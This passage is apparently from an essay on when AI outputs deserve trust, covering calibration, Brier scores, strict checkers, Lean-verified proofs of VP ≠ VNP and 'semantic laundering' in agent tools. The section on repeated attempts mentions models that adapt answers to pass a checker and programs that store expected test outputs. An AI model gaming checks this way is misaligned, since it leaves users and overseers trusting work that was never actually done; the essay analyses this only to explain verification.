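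A model can also state its confidence as a number, but even a well-calibrated number may not help anyone tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Calibration seems a natural measure of reliability. If a model is calibrated, 80 per cent of the statements it makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Goldman's objection that a person who is right about 70 per cent of everything could be perfectly calibrated by having 70 per cent confidence in every opinion, with no good reason for that figure in most cases. Jeffrey Dunn replies that the process also has to be calibrated in nearby cases, which rules out a coincidental match. But a model that is dependably right 90 per cent of the time and always states 90 per cent confidence would pass Dunn's test, even though it states the same confidence for its right and wrong answers.

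The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average of (C − T)² over all statements, where C is the stated confidence and T is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. The model that always states 90 per cent scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Now suppose another model, also right about 900 of 1,000 questions, gives zero confidence to 90 of its 100 wrong answers. It gives the other 910 answers 98.9 per cent, the share of them that are right. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores about 0.01. Calibration helps a user avoid luck only if the stated confidence also varies with whether the answer is right.

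### When something else does the checking

An independent checker can make even a very poor source useful. Let g be the share of a generator's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)f)

The table gives this chance for two generators and several checkers, each of which accepts every right answer.

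| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Generator right 90% of the time | Generator right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 in 100 | 91.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 in 100 | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | over 99.9999% | 99.99% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/f, where a is the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the checker is strict enough, accepted answers are very likely to be right even when the generator is usually wrong. Rejecting some right answers means more attempts, but it does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts only one wrong answer in a million but rejects half of all right answers. A generator that is right 1 per cent of the time would need about twice as many attempts as it would if the checker accepted every right answer, but 99.98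 per cent of its accepted answers would still be right.

The generator in the last column is right mostly by luck, since each of its correct answers could very easily have been wrong. But a user who believes only what the checker accepts would not easily have believed a wrong answer. If the generator had produced something else, it would almost certainly have been wrong, the checker would have rejected it, and the user would have formed no belief. Luck affects only whether the user gets an answer to believe. Engel calls this evidential luck, like that of the bank teller who happens to be looking when the robber's mask slips. The user can therefore know that an answer is right even if the generator produced it by luck and lacks that knowledge.

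This depends on f being as low as the user thinks. By the rule about error-free tests, testers would need to see a checker reject about 3,000 wrong answers without accepting any to be 95 per cent confident that it accepts no more than one in 1,000. For one in a million, they would need about three million. The wrong answers would also have to be typical of those the generator produces. Hardly any human reviewer or language model has passed such a test, so the best reason to trust a very strict checker is usually how it works.

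Agreement between two checkers is also weaker evidence if they share a mistake. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two people marked the same sample of answers and agreed on correctness 92.5 per cent of the time. But both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, against the marking rules. Their high agreement did not reveal this mistake, and a later audit reclassified 247 replies.

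### A proof that a machine can check

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, noted in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up many such products, and the only difference is that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A fast method exists for calculating determinants, with the number of steps growing roughly as the cube of the table's width. The new proofs establish that permanents have no comparably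 fast method. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed eventually exceeds any fixed power of its width.

To use Lean, someone first states the theorem in its formal language and defines any terms that Lean's libraries don't. A person or a model then writes the proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows by one of a fixed set of rules. The kernel therefore rejects a proof with a gap, however plausible or well written the proof is. Human graders often find such gaps in arguments that reach the right answer.

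Checking a proof in Lean excludes the luck that would matter most. Suppose an AI model had found its proof by trying thousands of ideas at random. A reader who believed the theorem because Lean accepted the proof would not be right by luck, because Lean would have rejected the failed attempts. A mathematical truth holds in every nearby case, so the test for luck is whether the reader could easily have come to believe a different, false theorem in the same way. That would require a fault in Lean's kernel or in what people entered into Lean.

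Readers do have to rely on Lean, but they can check it without bootstrapping, because the kernel is small enough for experts to examine and people have written separate programs that check the same proofs. Asking Lean to prove that its own rules are consistent would not help. Kurt Gödel proved that a system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. Such a proof would be worth as much as a man's assurance that he is honest, a comparison Thomas Reid made in the eighteenth century.

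Lean certifies that the formal statement follows from the definitions and the axioms. It leaves several things open.

One thing to check is whether the proof is complete. Lean lets authors leave marked gaps or add their own axioms, which a careless reader could miss. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list includes any gap.

It is harder to check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Lean's conventions sometimes differ from ordinary usage. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in its natural numbers, and a statement about subtraction can be provable for that reason alone. The meaning of a formal statement of VP ≠ VNP depends heavily on how it defines a calculation. If the definition accidentally allowed only positive constants, no calculation could subtract, and the "theorem" would be of a kind that Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved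 in 1982. Lean would still accept the proof. Someone who read the heading and concluded that VP ≠ VNP would be right only by luck, because what Lean had checked would not settle the question.

People have to compare the statement with its intended meaning, but this is much less work than checking the proof. They have to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, which may be a few pages, and can ignore the rest, however long it is. Proofs from two companies also help if each company wrote its own definitions, because both would have to make the same mistake. Lean doesn't guarantee that the English version matches the formal one, or that anyone understands why the theorem is true, so a reader can know that VP ≠ VNP without understanding why.

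### Many attempts against a lenient checker

Most answers, including diagnoses and historical claims, cannot be checked by fixed rules the way Lean checks proofs. Where checkers exist, they often test only part of what matters. A mathematics benchmark may compare final answers and ignore the reasoning. Tests for a computer program cover only some of its possible inputs, so a program that only stored the expected output for each test would pass them all.

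When a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, letting a model retry until an answer passes makes the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose a model faces 1,000 problems. On any attempt, it has an even chance of solving each of 500 problems and no chance of solving the other 500. The checker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in 1,000. With one attempt per problem, it accepts about 250 right answers and fewer than one wrong one, so 99.7 per cent of the accepted answers are right. Suppose instead that, with the same checker, the model can make up to 1,000 independent attempts at each problem, stopping when an answer is accepted. It solves nearly all of the easier 500. On each of the others, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, which adds about 316 wrong answers. Only about 61 per cent of the accepted answers are then right.

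A checker that accepts one wrong answer in a million would, over the same 1,000 attempts, accept a wrong answer on about 0.1 per cent of the impossible problems. So repeated attempts are safe only if the checker is strict enough. The calculation also assumes that wrong attempts are random. If a model can adjust its answers according to which ones pass, or if its developers reward it for passing, more and more of its wrong answers will be ones that the checker can't detect. The checker will then accept wrong answers more often than its past record suggests.

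A user who sees only the accepted answer can't tell whether it passed on the first attempt or the nine-hundredth, or whether the problem was within the model's ability. The user needs to know both the number of attempts and the model's ability to judge how strongly acceptance supports the answer.

### Tools that pass on generated text

Agents often seem to check their answers when they don't. An agent may call a tool, such as a database search or a calculator, and treat the result as evidence, but some tools are themselves language models. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes an agent that asks a "risk expert" tool to assess a task. The tool passes the request to a second language model, which replies that the risk is high. The program running the agent records this reply as a tool result, as it would a measurement, and the agent bases its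 recommendation on it.

Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. A weakly supported statement crosses a trusted interface and comes out with a higher standing, although nothing on the way has added to its support. By their definition, only a new observation or a new rule of inference that people have validated adds support. They divide tools into three classes:

- Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the state of the world.
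- Computations, such as sorting or filtering, derive results from observations by fixed steps.
- Generators, such as language models, produce new statements.

They argue that an agent should never count a generator's output as an observation. Their main theorem is that common agent designs can't avoid circular justification. It assumes that the program running the agent treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable statements, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets statements from language models influence how firmly the agent asserts other statements. One model can then propose a claim, a second can endorse it, and the program can mark it as validated without anyone having checked it against the world.

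Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to Gettier's cases, and the comparison is often apt. Suppose a nurse's agent reports that a drug database lists two drugs as safe together, but the "database" tool was a language model that guessed. If the drugs are in fact safe together, the nurse has a true belief and a good reason to trust databases, but the answer didn't come from one. She is like the man with the stopped clock, except that the agent's tool would guess every time it was used, whereas the man came across a stopped clock only once.

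Romanchuk and Bondar go too far in concluding that a language model's verdict can never add support, however good the model is. Their paper reports no experiments and decides the matter by the type of checker. But whether a second model's verdict is evidence depends on how often it passes wrong answers. If a source is right 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewer passes all of its right answers and 10 per cent of its wrong ones, then 98.9 per cent of the answers that pass are right, whether the reviewer is a sensor or a language model. The second model may also have learned facts that the first one didn't. Romanchuk and Bondar set this aside by assuming that a statement gets its standing only from its connection to observations and admissible rules, which a reliabilist would not accept.

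Their classification is still useful, because the label "tool result" doesn't show how reliable a result is. Lean counts as a computation in their scheme, since it applies validated rules, so a proof does gain support when Lean checks it. But if a language model translated the theorem into Lean and nobody read the translation, the claim that the formal statement means VP ≠ VNP would still be generated text. Classifying tools by their form can also mislead. A query to a hospital's table counts as an observation, but if someone filled in the table with a chatbot's answers, the query will return those answers as if they were hospital records.
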